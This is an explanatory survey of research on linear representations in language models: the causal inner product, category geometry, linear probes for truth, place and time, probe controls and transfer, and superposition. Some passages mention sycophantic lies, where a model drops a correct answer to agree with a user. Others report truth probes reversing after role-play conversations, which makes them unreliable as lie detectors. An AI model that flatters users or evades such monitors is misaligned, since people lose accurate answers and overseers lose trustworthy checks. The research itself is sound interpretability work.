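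The log-odds theorem shows that the same vector works for the subspace and measurement senses, but editing may need a different one. Suppose the unembedding vectors are (0, 0) for "king", (1, 0) for "queen", (1, 1) for "roi" and (2, 1) for "reine". The gender difference is g = (1, 0) and the difference between English and French is f = (1, 1). Adding g to an activation raises the log-odds of "queen" against "king" by 1, as intended, but it also raises the log-odds of "roi" against "king" by 1, which makes the output more French. Adding (1, −1) instead raises the gender log-odds by 1 and leaves the language log-odds unchanged, so the vector for editing gender is 45 degrees from g, the vector for measuring it.

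### The causal inner product

An inner product is a generalized dot product, ⟨a, b⟩ = a · (Mb), where M is a symmetric matrix that gives every nonzero vector a positive length. Park and colleagues call an inner product causal if all causally separable concepts are orthogonal under it. For gender and language, this means g · (Mf) = 0, or equivalently (Mg) · f = 0. The vector Mg then has a positive effect on gender and no effect on language, as an edit requires, so multiplying by M converts a measuring vector into an editing vector.

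One could look for M by collecting thousands of concepts and making them all orthogonal, but this would take far too much data. Park and colleagues use an assumption about vocabulary instead: learning that a randomly chosen word is French tells you almost nothing about whether it refers to a man or a woman. Let C be the covariance matrix of the unembedding vectors, which records how widely they spread in each direction. If d₁ and d₂ are the editing vectors of two separable concepts, the assumption says that a random word's dot products with them are uncorrelated:

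d₁ · (Cd₂) = 0

Substituting d₁ = Mg₁ and d₂ = Mg₂ gives g₁ · (MCMg₂) = 0. If M is the inverse of C, then MCM is simply M, and the condition becomes g₁ · (Mg₂) = 0, the definition of a causal inner product. The formula is therefore

⟨a, b⟩ = a · (C⁻¹b)

In the four-word example, C has the rows (0.5, 0.25) and (0.25, 0.25), and its inverse has the rows (4, −4) and (−4, 8). Multiplying g by the inverse gives (4, −4), which points the same way as the correct editing vector (1, −1).

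The inverse covariance is one of many solutions, because the full theorem leaves one positive number per dimension undetermined. Park and colleagues set these numbers to 1 because they had no principle for choosing them. The assumption also concerns words drawn evenly from the vocabulary, so a rare fragment counts as much as "the". In actual text, gender and language may well be correlated.

Whitening gives the same result by multiplying the unembedding vectors by C to the power −½ and the activations by C to the power ½. The unembedding vectors then spread equally in every direction, the ordinary dot product becomes the causal one, and a single vector represents a concept in all three senses. Stretching the original space no longer affects angles or distances, because the change in C cancels the stretch.

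### Tests on word pairs

Park and colleagues tested the theory on the 7-billion-parameter Llama-2. They used 27 concepts, mostly from the BATS analogy questions, with 4 to 63 word pairs each. They computed each concept's direction from all but one of its pairs and checked whether the left-out pair lined up with that direction. For 26 concepts, the left-out pairs lined up much better than random pairs did. The exception was the relation between a thing and its part, such as "bus" and "seats".

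Under the causal inner product, most of the 27 directions were nearly orthogonal to one another, and most of the exceptions made sense. Directions for verb forms overlapped with one another, as did directions for language pairs. The capitalization direction overlapped with those for every language pair except the French–Spanish pair, perhaps because those two languages have similar capitalization rules.

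The ordinary dot product also did surprisingly well on Llama-2, but under it the direction from common to rare words overlapped heavily with many unrelated concepts. In Gemma-2B it failed to capture the groupings at all, while the causal inner product still worked. Jiang and colleagues attribute the dot product's partial success to training, which often makes a concept's measuring and editing vectors nearly parallel. A concept's editing vector must have a small dot product with the measuring vectors of unrelated concepts, so the measuring vectors of unrelated concepts end up nearly orthogonal to one another too.

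In the test of the measurement sense, the direction from French to Spanish separated passages of French and Spanish Wikipedia, but the gender direction did not. To test the intervention sense, Park and colleagues took prompts such as "Long live the", for which the model's most likely next word was "king", and added growing multiples of C⁻¹g to the final activation. This made "queen" the most likely word and hardly changed the odds of "King" against "king". The result is weaker evidence than a successful edit usually provides, because at the last layer a given edit changes these log-odds by the same amount whatever the prompt. The experiment therefore confirms a property of the word vectors but does not test any further computation.

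### Categories and hierarchies

Many concepts have no natural opposite. No word, for example, differs from "dog" only in not being an animal. *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and colleagues, 2024) extends the theory to such concepts. Under its definition, adding the "animal" vector must make animal words more likely without changing their odds relative to one another. Every animal word must therefore have the same dot product with the vector. With a suitable choice of origin, every other word has a dot product of zero.

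Suppose that after whitening, the vector for "animal" is (2, 0, 0), the one for "mammal" is (2, 1, 0) and the one for "bird" is (2, 0, 1). The table shows how two edits change the scores of four words.

| Word | Vector | Adding "animal" | Adding "bird" minus "mammal" |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog | (2, 1, −4) | +4 | −5 |
| sparrow | (2, −4, 1) | +4 | +5 |
| trout | (2, −4, −4) | +4 | 0 |
| table | (0, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 |

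The "animal" vector is orthogonal to "bird" minus "mammal" and to "mammal" minus "animal". The theorem predicts that any category's vector is orthogonal to the differences within the category. The "mammal" and "bird" vectors have a cosine of 0.8 because both contain the "animal" vector. A category with several kinds is represented by a shape with one corner for each kind, such as a triangle for mammals, birds and fish.

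The researchers estimated vectors for 593 noun categories and 364 verb categories from WordNet in Gemma-2B. They used 70% of each category's words to estimate its vector, then projected the remaining words and a set of random words onto it. The theory predicts a scaled value of 1 for members and 0 for other words. The held-out members were close to 1 and the random words close to 0. Results in Llama-3-8B were much the same.

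They also added the direction from plants to animals to the final activations. On average, this raised the log-odds of animal words against plant words by 5.1 and changed the log-odds of reptiles against mammals by only −0.06. However, the second change varied across pairs of mammals and reptiles, with a standard deviation of about 1.2, which is enough to multiply or divide the odds by more than three.

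### Random categories are nearly orthogonal too

Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues objected in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* (2025) that this geometry would appear even if the model had learned nothing about categories. They ran the same code on nonsense categories, one of which included "toaster", "penguin", "jelly" and "cactus", and on randomly generated unembedding vectors. Both produced similar right angles and shapes with corners.

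In a space of n dimensions, the cosine between two random vectors averages zero, with a standard deviation of 1/√n. For Llama-2's 4,096 dimensions, that is about 0.016. Whitening makes word vectors even closer to orthogonal. If a model had as many dimensions as words, whitening could make all the word vectors exactly orthogonal, and any nested set of labels would then satisfy the theorem. Real vocabularies are much larger than the number of dimensions, so this argument holds only approximately. Finding that vectors form the corners of a shape is equally weak evidence, because a random vector almost never falls inside the shape formed by a few others.

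Golechha and colleagues also found that words for joy have projections near zero on the "sadness" vector, and argued that opposites should point in opposite directions. This criticism is less convincing, because the theory predicts a projection of zero on a category's vector for every word outside that category, and represents the contrast between joy and sadness as the difference between their vectors.

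Still, some of the orthogonality can come from the way researchers estimate the vectors. Suppose a category's vector p were the average of the vectors c₁ to cₘ of its subcategories. Then

(c₁ − p) · p + … + (cₘ − p) · p = 0

whatever the vectors are, so the differences would be orthogonal to p on average. Park and colleagues use a more elaborate estimate than an average, but a similar effect showed up when they assigned the unembedding vectors to words at random. "Mammal" minus "animal" was still orthogonal to "animal", because every word on the mammal list was also on the animal list.

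They therefore repeated the test with a separate random 70% of the words for each category, which breaks this nesting. The cosine stayed near zero with the real vectors but moved to about −0.2 with the shuffled vectors, far outside the range expected for random vectors. Golechha and colleagues do not discuss this control.

The objection also doesn't apply to other evidence. Held-out members of a category have projections close to 1 with real vectors but close to 0 with shuffled ones, so a random category would fail this test. Related categories such as mammals and birds also have similar vectors, and shuffling removes the similarity. The unembedding vectors therefore do reflect categories, though right angles alone are poor evidence of this. Nava and Wyart showed that word statistics may be enough to explain why the vectors reflect categories.

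### Tests and revisions from 2026

Linear maps from a concept to its parent category provide evidence that does not rely on right angles. In *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026), such maps found the right parent 74% to 84% of the time in four Llama and Qwen models. Accuracy fell below 2% when the researchers shuffled the parent labels in the test data but kept the maps they had already fitted. This control is weaker than it looks, because a map that gives the right parent 84% of the time can match a wrong one at most 16% of the time. Fitting new maps to shuffled labels would be a harder test.

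The causal inner product has been less successful as a practical tool. Acharya, Rimal and Dhakal (2026), in *Concepts Whisper While Syntax Shouts*, tried to use it to carry concept directions from one language to another in 17 models. They whitened each language's space, found the rotation that best matched the two spaces, and compared the transported direction with one computed directly in the second language. Across 68 combinations of model and language pair, this method beat a plain rotation 50.3% of the time.

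As a control, Acharya and colleagues used a fake covariance matrix with the same eigenvalues (the amounts of spread) as the real one but random eigenvectors (the directions of spread). It beat the plain rotation 51.0% of the time, so the real directions gave no measurable advantage. This does not refute the claim that separable concepts are orthogonal, because the test used a different covariance matrix for each language, and Park and colleagues' theory does not imply that directions transfer between languages.

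Another of their findings fits the theory better. Differences between unembedding vectors lay mainly in directions where the words vary a lot, while differences between final-layer activations lay mainly where the words vary little. This contrast would be expected under the causal inner product, because multiplying g by C⁻¹ divides each component by the words' variance in that direction, so an editing vector has more of its length where the words vary little. The effect varied in size between models, and by one measure it was almost absent in Llama-3.2-3B.

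*The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (Xiong, 2026) proposes a definition of concepts that does not need angles between them. Each attribute, such as "can fly", has a direction and a threshold, and an object has the attribute if its dot product with the direction reaches the threshold. A concept is the region where several such conditions hold. For example, "bird" might require feathers and egg-laying, and adding "can hunt" would narrow it toward "eagle". Stretching the space keeps the same objects in each region as long as the attribute directions are adjusted to compensate.

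Xiong had GPT-4o choose attributes for objects in WordNet and label which objects have them. For animals, directions and thresholds in Gemma-7B recovered the labels with an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 83%, compared with 50% for a baseline using averages and 45% for random directions. Predicting which concepts include which others was harder, with a best score of 77%. The baseline using averages did better in one of the 15 combinations of model and subject, plants in Mistral-7B.

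These scores are the main evidence for the proposal, because any table of objects and attributes produces a lattice. In a lattice, any two concepts have a closest common generalization and a broadest common refinement. The refinements that Xiong's method finds are also imprecise. For "sparrow" and "robin", it returned "sparrow", "robin" and "songbird", although no bird is both a sparrow and a robin.

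### Which changes count as a new description

According to *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, researchers should state which transformations they regard as changing only how a representation is described. If every invertible linear map counts, parallelism and the dimension of a subspace are properties of the representation, but angles and lengths are not. If only rotations and uniform rescaling count, angles are properties too. Lengths are properties only if rescaling is also excluded. Different versions of the hypothesis require different choices, so the paper treats the hypothesis as a family of claims.

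If a matrix A transforms the activations, a steering vector v becomes Av, but a linear probe w must become A⁻ᵀw to give the same readings. Both vectors have the same number of entries, and researchers often calculate the cosine between them, but that cosine has no fixed meaning until they choose an inner product. The dispute between Park and colleagues and Golechha and colleagues likewise becomes a question of which inner product makes orthogonality informative.

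According to the paper, the angles between concepts in a trained model are facts about that model, since it has one particular set of weights, but researchers should show that the angles recur across training runs before drawing a more general conclusion.

### The theory covers only the last layer

The causal inner product is computed from the unembedding vectors. The spread of these vectors may not describe how later layers respond to an activation in the middle of the model, where the clearest directions tend to be. Both papers by Park and colleagues leave the geometry of earlier layers open.

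Some findings suggest that part of the geometry also holds in earlier layers. *Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities* (2026) reports that the difference between a child concept and its parent was nearly orthogonal to the parent at every layer. The average cosine between child and parent was 0.72. These results need a control for how the vectors were estimated, because averaging alone can produce such right angles.

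Acharya and colleagues also examined layers about three-quarters of the way through two Gemma models and one Llama model. They took concept directions from sparse autoencoders, networks trained to rewrite activations as sums of a few learned directions. These directions also lay mainly where the word vectors vary little. The spread of the word vectors therefore seems relevant before the last layer, but this does not show that it is the right basis for measuring angles there.

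### Why the allowed maps need a limit

A researcher who allows more kinds of maps will find more representations, and with no limit on the maps, almost any claim that a model represents a concept becomes true. Sutter and colleagues made this argument about nonlinear maps in 2025. Suppose a researcher may transform the final activations with any reversible function before looking for a concept, and every text in the dataset has a different activation. Some function then puts a 1 in the first coordinate for every text about a woman and a 0 for every text about a man. Another function separates texts with a prime number of letters from the rest in the same way.

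The researcher can even choose the function so that changing the first coordinate turns the activation for a sentence about a king into the one for the matching sentence about a queen. The model then produces the output it would have produced for the sentence about a queen, so the concept passes tests of both formation and use. This would also work on a model with random weights, provided that its activations for different texts were all different, because the structure comes from the function rather than the model.

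Requiring maps to be linear helps, but it is not enough when there is too little data. A linear function of 4,096 numbers can reproduce any labels for 1,000 texts whose activations are linearly independent. Such a function is evidence that the model represents a concept only if it also works on texts the researcher did not use to fit it.

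## Reading concepts from activations with linear probes

A linear probe is a linear function fitted to a model's activations to read one concept from them. Researchers usually treat its score on new texts as evidence that the model has formed the concept. Building a probe is easy, but it is harder to tell what a good score means and whether the same direction will work on other texts.

### Building a probe

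The first step is to collect texts and label them. For a truth probe, the texts could be statements such as "The city of Hanoi is in Poland", which would be labeled false.

The next step is to choose a layer and a position in the text, because many activations cannot contain the answer. At the word "Hanoi", for example, the model has not yet read the name of the country. To find the useful activations, Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, asked Llama-2 models whether the statement "The city of Chicago is in Canada" was true. They then replaced one activation at a time with the matching one from a statement about Toronto, and measured how far the answer moved toward "TRUE". The activations that mattered were at the city's name, at the end of the statement, including its full stop, and at the final position, where the model gives its answer. They therefore probed for truth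 at the full stop. Other researchers often fit a probe at every layer and keep the one that does best on a validation set separate from the final test set.

The third step is to find the direction. Logistic regression models the probability that a statement is true as

P(true) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · h + b)))

and adjusts the vector w and the offset b to make the correct labels as probable as possible. The difference of means needs no such fitting. It is the average activation of the true statements minus that of the false ones, and a statement counts as true if its dot product with this vector is above a threshold. For a quantity such as latitude, researchers often use ridge regression, which minimizes the squared error plus a penalty on the length of w.

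Finally, the researcher tests the probe on texts not used to fit it. A common score is the AUROC, the probability that a random positive example gets a higher reading than a random negative one. It is 1 for a perfect probe, 0.5 for guessing and 0 for a probe that ranks every pair backwards. The test texts usually come from the same source as the training texts, so a high score rules out simple memorization but is little evidence that the probe works on texts from other sources.

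### Why the two methods can give different directions

Suppose a true statement adds (2, 0) to the activation and a false one subtracts it. Formal wording adds (1, 1) and informal wording subtracts it. All four combinations are equally common, so truth and formality are statistically independent, but their directions are not orthogonal.

| Statement | Activation | Dot product with (1, 0) | Dot product with (1, −1) |
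|---|---|---|---|
| True, formal | (3, 1) | 3 | 2 |
| True, informal | (1, −1) | 1 | 2 |
| False, formal | (−1, 1) | −1 | −2 |
| False, informal | (−3, −1) | −3 | −2 |

The true statements average (2, 0) and the false ones (−2, 0), so the difference of means is (4, 0), which points along the truth direction. Logistic regression moves toward the direction that leaves the widest gap between the classes, which is (1, −1), 45 degrees from the truth direction. The gap is about 2.8 wide along (1, −1) and 2 wide along (1, 0).

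The direction from logistic regression is better for measuring truth, because wording does not affect its readings. It is worse for editing, because adding (1, −1) is the same as adding (2, 0) and subtracting (1, 1), which makes the statement less formal as well as more true. The theory of the last layer also uses different vectors for measuring and editing, and a similar correction connects them here. Marks and Tegmark multiply the difference of means by the inverse of the covariance within the two classes. If each coordinate also has random noise with a variance of 0.1, this turns the difference (4, 0) into a multiple of (1.1, −1).

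The difference of means also has a weakness when concepts are correlated in the training texts. Suppose wording has a stronger effect, (3, 3), and 95% of true statements are formal while 95% of false ones are informal. The true statements then average (4.7, 2.7). An informal true statement has the activation (−1, −3), whose dot product with (4.7, 2.7) is −12.8, so the probe classifies it as false. Because the probe in effect classifies by wording, it is right 95% of the time on texts with the same correlation but only 5% of the time on texts with the opposite one.

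### Othello and the choice of concept

Two studies from 2022 and 2023 show how much a probe's score can depend on how researchers define the concept. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer on 20 million random games of Othello, in which two players place black and white discs on a board and flip each other's discs. Each move was one token, and the training data included neither the board nor the rules. The model's top prediction was an illegal move only 0.01% of the time.

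Li and colleagues tested whether the model kept track of the board by fitting probes that classified each tile as black, white or empty. Linear probes got at least 20% of tiles wrong, not much better than the error rate of about 27% for a network with random weights. Probes with a hidden layer, which can compute nonlinear functions, got as few as 1.7% wrong. The researchers concluded that the model represented the board nonlinearly.

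*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) changed only the labels. Linear probes were 62% to 75% accurate, depending on the layer, when the labels were "black", "white" and "empty". Accuracy rose to between 91% and 99.6% when the labels were "mine", "yours" and "empty", from the point of view of the player about to move.

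The two sets of labels contain the same information once one knows whose turn it is, but a linear function cannot convert one into the other. Let m be 1 if a disc belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent, and let p be 1 on Black's turns and −1 on White's. The disc's color is then

color = m × p

with 1 for black and −1 for white. A linear probe can add m and p, but it cannot multiply them. The relative labels probably suit the model's task better, because the same rule for legal moves then works for both players.

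Nanda and colleagues also tested whether the model uses these directions. To flip a disc, they added the "mine" or "yours" direction for that tile to the residual stream at every layer and compared the model's top predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. The average number of errors fell from 2.72 without the edit to 0.10. Adding the "empty" direction to erase a disc reduced errors from 2.73 to 0.02. Late in the game, however, the model often computed the legal moves at an earlier layer than the one where probes could read the whole board, so it probably has shortcuts that don't need the full board state.

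### Places and dates

In *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (2023), Gurnee and Tegmark extended probing from categories to quantities. They gave Llama-2 models the names of 39,585 places and 37,539 historical figures, among other things, and used ridge regression to predict locations and dates from the activation at the last token of each name. They measured accuracy with R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for always guessing the average. In the largest model, R² was 0.91 for the coordinates of places around the world and 0.84 for the year a person died, but only 0.36 for locations within New York City. Nonlinear probes did hardly any better.

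The researchers saw that such a result need not mean the model has a map. If the model had a separate direction for each country, a latitude probe could add up these directions, each weighted by its country's latitude. It would put every French town in the middle of France and still score well. To test this, they left out one country at a time when fitting the probe. They measured the error for each place as the share of other places whose predicted positions were closer to its true location than its own prediction was. This error rose from 7% to 16%, compared with 50% for random guesses. The probe tended to put the left-out country in the right direction from the others but not in the right spot, which the researchers considered weak evidence for a map.

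In *World Properties without World Models*, Barenholtz (2026) repeated the analysis with static word vectors like those from word2vec, averaging the vectors of the words in each name. R² was 0.50 to 0.59 for coordinates and 0.42 to 0.57 for year of death. Language models did considerably better, but most of their advantage came from putting places in the right country and people in the right century. Every representation tested was poor at ordering places within a country or people within a century. Fixed vectors for whole Wikipedia articles, which distinguish between places or people that share a name, matched Llama-2-7B on year of death.

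These results are consistent with the claim that place and time are linearly readable, and they extend it to simpler models. But they make a high R² weaker evidence of an internal map or timeline, because a probe can achieve much of that score using only information about which words occur together.

### True and false statements

Truth is harder to probe for, because no word marks a statement as true. Marks and Tegmark trained probes on simple statements about one topic, such as cities, numbers or Spanish words, and tested them on other topics. In the 13- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama-2, probes trained only on comparisons of two numbers were more than 95% accurate at judging whether translations from Spanish were correct. Probes transferred less well in the 7-billion-parameter version.

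The truth probes must have used information other than how probable the text is. True statements about cities tend to be more probable, with a correlation of 0.85 between truth and log probability. But for negated statements the correlation is −0.63, because "France" is a likely word after "The city of Paris is not in" even though it makes the statement false. Probes that the researchers trained to tell probable text from improbable text did worse than chance on some datasets where probable statements tended to be false.

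Truth probes can also fail on negated statements. In *The Geometry of Truth*, the truth directions for plain and negated city statements were opposite in the early layers of the 13-billion-parameter model, then became roughly orthogonal, and finally aligned. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) reports a similar pattern. Probes for simple facts were nearly perfect from layer 4 onward, but in layers 4 to 10 they had an AUROC of about 0 on negated facts, meaning they scored false statements above true ones. This reversal disappeared in the middle layers. One explanation is that early layers represent how closely two words are associated, such as "Paris" and "France", which matches truth only in statements without "not".

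*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) proposes that training produces a truth direction because true statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false ones near other false ones. A model that distinguishes the two kinds of text can then predict the next tokens better. In the paper's experiments, a one-layer transformer first memorized individual facts and much later separated true from false statements along a line, which lowered its prediction loss further. If large models learn the same way, truth directions help them predict text.

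### Other explanations for a high score

A probe with enough parameters may learn the task itself instead of reading the answer from the model's activations. To measure this, *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) tested probes for 45 parts of speech on ELMo, an older language model that is not a transformer. It also used a control task, in which every word in the vocabulary has a random label. For example, "dog" might count as an adverb wherever it appears. The model cannot have learned such labels, so a probe can get them right only by memorizing which word has which label.

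| Probe | Accuracy on parts of speech | Accuracy on random labels | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The two probes are equally good at the real task, but the nonlinear one can memorize almost any set of labels, so its score is weaker evidence about ELMo. The control can also change which layer looks best. ELMo's first layer gave slightly higher accuracy on parts of speech than its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but the second had the larger difference in accuracy between the real and random tasks. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) argues that the control hardly resembles a natural task, since a lookup table would solve it for every word in the training data. The control is still more demanding than shuffling the labels separately for each text. No probe can predict shuffled labels on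 new texts, so a chance score shows only that the test has no data leakage.

A probe may also detect a property that is only correlated with the concept. Nabi (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Directions*, looked for a direction that separates reasoning problems from factual questions in Qwen3-0.6B, a small model. In the first version of the data, prompt length alone separated the two groups with about 97% accuracy. After Nabi matched the lengths, the difference-of-means direction was 99.75% accurate, but a classifier based only on which words each prompt contained still reached 96%. The direction may therefore distinguish mathematical vocabulary from trivia vocabulary as much as it distinguishes reasoning from recall.

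A probe's accuracy also doesn't measure how much the model uses the probe's direction. Marks and Tegmark added truth directions to the activations of false statements and measured how far the model's true-or-false output moved toward its usual output for true statements. In the 13-billion-parameter model, when the probes were trained on statements about cities, the direction from logistic regression moved the output 13% of the way and the difference of means moved it 77%, although the two were about equally accurate as probes. The difference of means between probable and improbable text moved it 70% of the way, even though it was a poor truth probe.

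### How well directions transfer to new data

*Do You CARE to Generalize?* (Karlekar, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tested how well probes transfer when their training data is deliberately skewed. One concept was whether the subject of a sentence is singular or plural. In the training data, 95% of singular subjects were in simple phrases such as "The grandfather", and 95% of plural subjects were in longer phrases with a relative clause. The table gives the accuracy of three probes at one layer of GPT-2.

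| Direction | Same correlation as in training | No correlation | Reversed correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 93.3% | 50.0% | 6.0% |
| Logistic regression | 93.2% | 56.6% | 19.2% |
| CARE, shared direction | 99.4% | 90.9% | 84.5% |

The difference of means captured almost only sentence structure, much as the probe in the two-dimensional example captured wording. Logistic regression could in principle have used the 5% of exceptions to find the right direction, but it did only slightly better. CARE, the researchers' method, requires each training example to be labeled with the kind of phrase it contains. It then fits one direction shared by all the kinds, plus a correction for each kind that is orthogonal to that direction.

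The shared direction also helped on a dataset not used in training, where it was 79.7% accurate for harmful requests to Gemma-2B, compared with 66.5% for the best alternative. But for harmful requests to Qwen2.5-7B, its accuracy fell to between 45% and 52% when the correlation was reversed. The experiment shows how a direction can fail, but few real datasets are as skewed as these, so it doesn't measure how often directions will fail in practice.

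Another approach is to remove shortcuts from the labels. In *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs*, Bhandari, Harshith M R and colleagues (2026) wanted to detect when a model's own answers are wrong. Wrong answers may differ from right ones in length or style, so the researchers added "True" or "False" after each answer and trained the probe to read whether that word was correct. They used equal numbers of right and wrong answers followed by each word, so neither the answer's style nor the added word alone predicts the label.

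Bhandari and colleagues trained nonlinear probes on one set of trivia questions and tested them on two others. AUROC was 0.68 to 0.74 on one and 0.57 to 0.68 on the other, and the new labels beat ordinary ones in five of six comparisons. The probes did better than chance but were far from reliable. Linear probes usually did worse, which the researchers take as evidence that one direction misses part of the signal. But their labels may account for some of the gap. Whether the added word is correct is a product of two yes-or-no variables, like the color of an Othello disc, so a linear probe can read it only if the model has already combined the two.

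Results for medical exam questions are mixed. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) found that the truth direction stayed largely intact when the style of language changed, but not under negation or on a different exam. *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (2026) found that linear probes could still do well when trained and tested on each kind of data separately. The activations therefore still contained information about correctness but encoded it differently, especially for long answers.

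### One truth direction or several

Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* that general and specialized truth directions coexist. In Llama-3.3-70B, they fitted a probe to each of five kinds of truth: definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction and ethics. Each probe worked well on the other four kinds. But the probes had an AUROC of only about 0.55 on sycophantic lies, in which the model gives up its original answer to agree with the user. They also failed when a prompt told the model to pretend to be dishonest, partly because a true statement then counted as the lie.

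A single linear probe trained on all these kinds of data did well on each of them. Ying and colleagues conclude that a general direction exists and that probes trained on narrow data fail to find it. As with latitude and countries, the evidence is incomplete because a probe could add up several specialized directions, each of which matters only for its own kind of data. Success on a kind of lie missing from the training data would be more convincing.

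The researchers also found a good predictor of transfer. The ordinary cosine between two probes explained 56% of the variation in how well one worked on the other's data. A version that takes the covariance Σ of the test activations into account explained 98%:

cos(a, b) = a · (Σb) / √[(a · (Σa)) (b · (Σb))]

This quantity is the correlation between the two probes' readings on the test texts. Since b is a nearly perfect probe for those texts, a probe whose readings correlate with b's must also do well. The close fit is therefore less surprising than it looks, but it still shows that the ordinary cosine can be misleading.

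Nabi's second experiment compared Qwen3-0.6B with a version trained further by reinforcement learning on math problems. In both versions, the difference of means between reasoning problems and factual questions separated the two groups perfectly, with an AUROC of 1.00. However, the cosine between the two versions' directions averaged only 0.45 across layers and fell to 0.17 in the middle of the model. Nabi concludes that the training preserved the information but changed the direction that carries it.

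The finding is a good reason to refit a probe after further training. Each direction was scored only on its own version of the model, so the finding doesn't show that the old direction would have failed. Even within one version, the directions from logistic regression and the difference of means had an average cosine of 0.85. The cosine fell to about 0.73 at one layer, where both directions still separated the groups almost perfectly. A cosine of 0.45 is also far above the roughly 0.03 typical of random vectors with 1,024 dimensions.

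### Changes within a conversation

A probe's readings can also reverse while the model's weights stay the same. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) studied Google's Gemma 3 with 27 billion parameters. They asked yes-or-no questions, supplied both possible answers, and trained a probe to read from an answer's activation whether that answer was factual. The probe worked on new questions at the start of a conversation. After a user said it was "opposite day" and the conversation included two examples of reversed answers, the probe rated false answers as more factual than true ones.

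The probe might have been reading which answer the model was supposed to give. The researchers therefore added opposite-day conversations to the training data, so the probe had to find a direction that was correct in both settings. They then had the model process two prewritten conversations. In one, an AI system discusses its consciousness. In the other, it makes claims about the spiritual power of chakras and ends by describing itself as a god. The table compares the model's accuracy with the probe's readings.

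| Questions | Model's accuracy at the start | Model's accuracy after the conversation | Probe's readings after the conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% | 95.0% after either conversation | Roughly unchanged |
| The model's consciousness | 86.4% | 36.4% | Reversed |
| Chakras | 77.8% | 0% | Reversed |

In a scripted argument between two AI systems about whether they are conscious, the readings flipped back and forth depending on which side the model was playing. They changed much less after two science-fiction stories, one about a civilization inside the sun and one about a language model that becomes conscious. The reversals were somewhat weaker in the 12-billion-parameter version of the model and almost absent in the 4-billion-parameter version.

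Lampinen and colleagues suggest that the representations follow the role the model is playing. This fits the table, where the readings reversed only for questions that the model had begun to answer differently. Such a probe would be unreliable as a lie detector, because it would classify false answers as true in the same conversations that had led the model to give them.

The evidence against stable truth directions is still limited. The researchers tested only a small number of conversations, most of them involving role-play, and their probe's training data contained nothing like the conversations that reversed its classifications. Training on more varied conversations might reveal a direction that holds up better, as training on several kinds of lies did for Ying and colleagues.

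## How a model can hold more concepts than it has dimensions

Llama-2-7b has 4,096 dimensions in its residual stream, but it can distinguish far more people, places and things than that. A space of d dimensions can hold only d directions that are all at right angles (orthogonal) to one another, so the model can't give every concept its own orthogonal direction. The most common explanation for how models represent more than d concepts is superposition, which means using directions that are only nearly orthogonal. A space can hold many more of these, but a reading of one concept then includes small contributions from others.

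### Three concepts in a plane

At most two directions in a plane can be orthogonal. Three concepts can still share the plane if their directions are 120 degrees apart:

A = (1, 0), B = (−0.5, 0.87), C = (−0.5, −0.87)

Suppose the activation is the sum of the directions of the active concepts, and we read each concept by taking the dot product of the activation with that concept's direction.

| Active concepts | Activation | Readings of A, B, C | Readings with negatives set to 0 |
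|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| A and B | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| A, B and C | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

When only A is active, B and C each have a false reading of −0.5, known as interference. A threshold at zero, which many neural networks apply anyway, removes the interference in this case. When two concepts are active, the right ones still pass the threshold, but at half their true strength. When all three are active, the directions cancel and the activation is the same as if none were. The arrangement therefore works only if the concepts are sparse, meaning that few are active at the same time.

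More concepts make the problem worse. With five directions 72 degrees apart, one active concept gives each of its two neighbors a reading of 0.31, so the threshold has to be higher, perhaps 0.5. If two concepts are active and an inactive one lies between them, the inactive concept has a reading of 0.62 and the active ones only 0.19 each, so only the inactive concept passes the threshold.

In *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), Elhage, Hume and colleagues proposed that neural networks use superposition, which means representing more features than they have dimensions. They trained very small networks to compress a list of numbers into fewer dimensions and then recover it, with any negative outputs set to zero. When many of the numbers were usually nonzero, the networks kept only as many as they had dimensions. When nonzero numbers were rare, the networks stored more numbers than they had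 dimensions, using directions arranged in shapes such as triangles and pentagons. The researchers chose how often the numbers were nonzero, so the experiment shows that training can produce superposition but not that language models rely on it.

### How many concepts fit

In February 2026, Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, worked out how much room superposition provides. Their construction starts with m random vectors in d dimensions. For any two of them, the probability that the cosine is larger than μ in either direction is at most 2 exp(−dμ²/2). There are about m²/2 pairs, so some choice of vectors keeps every pair within the limit as long as m is no larger than

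m = exp(dμ²/4)

In 4,096 dimensions, a limit of 0.1 allows angles up to about 6 degrees away from a right angle and guarantees room for about 28,000 directions. A limit of 0.2 guarantees room for more than 10¹⁷.

However, interference adds up. If k concepts are active, each at a strength of at most 1, the false part of a reading can reach kμ. To keep it at or below 0.5 with five active concepts, μ can be at most 0.1, and 4,096 dimensions are enough for 28,000 concepts. With ten active concepts, μ can be at most 0.05, and the same number of concepts needs 16,384 dimensions.

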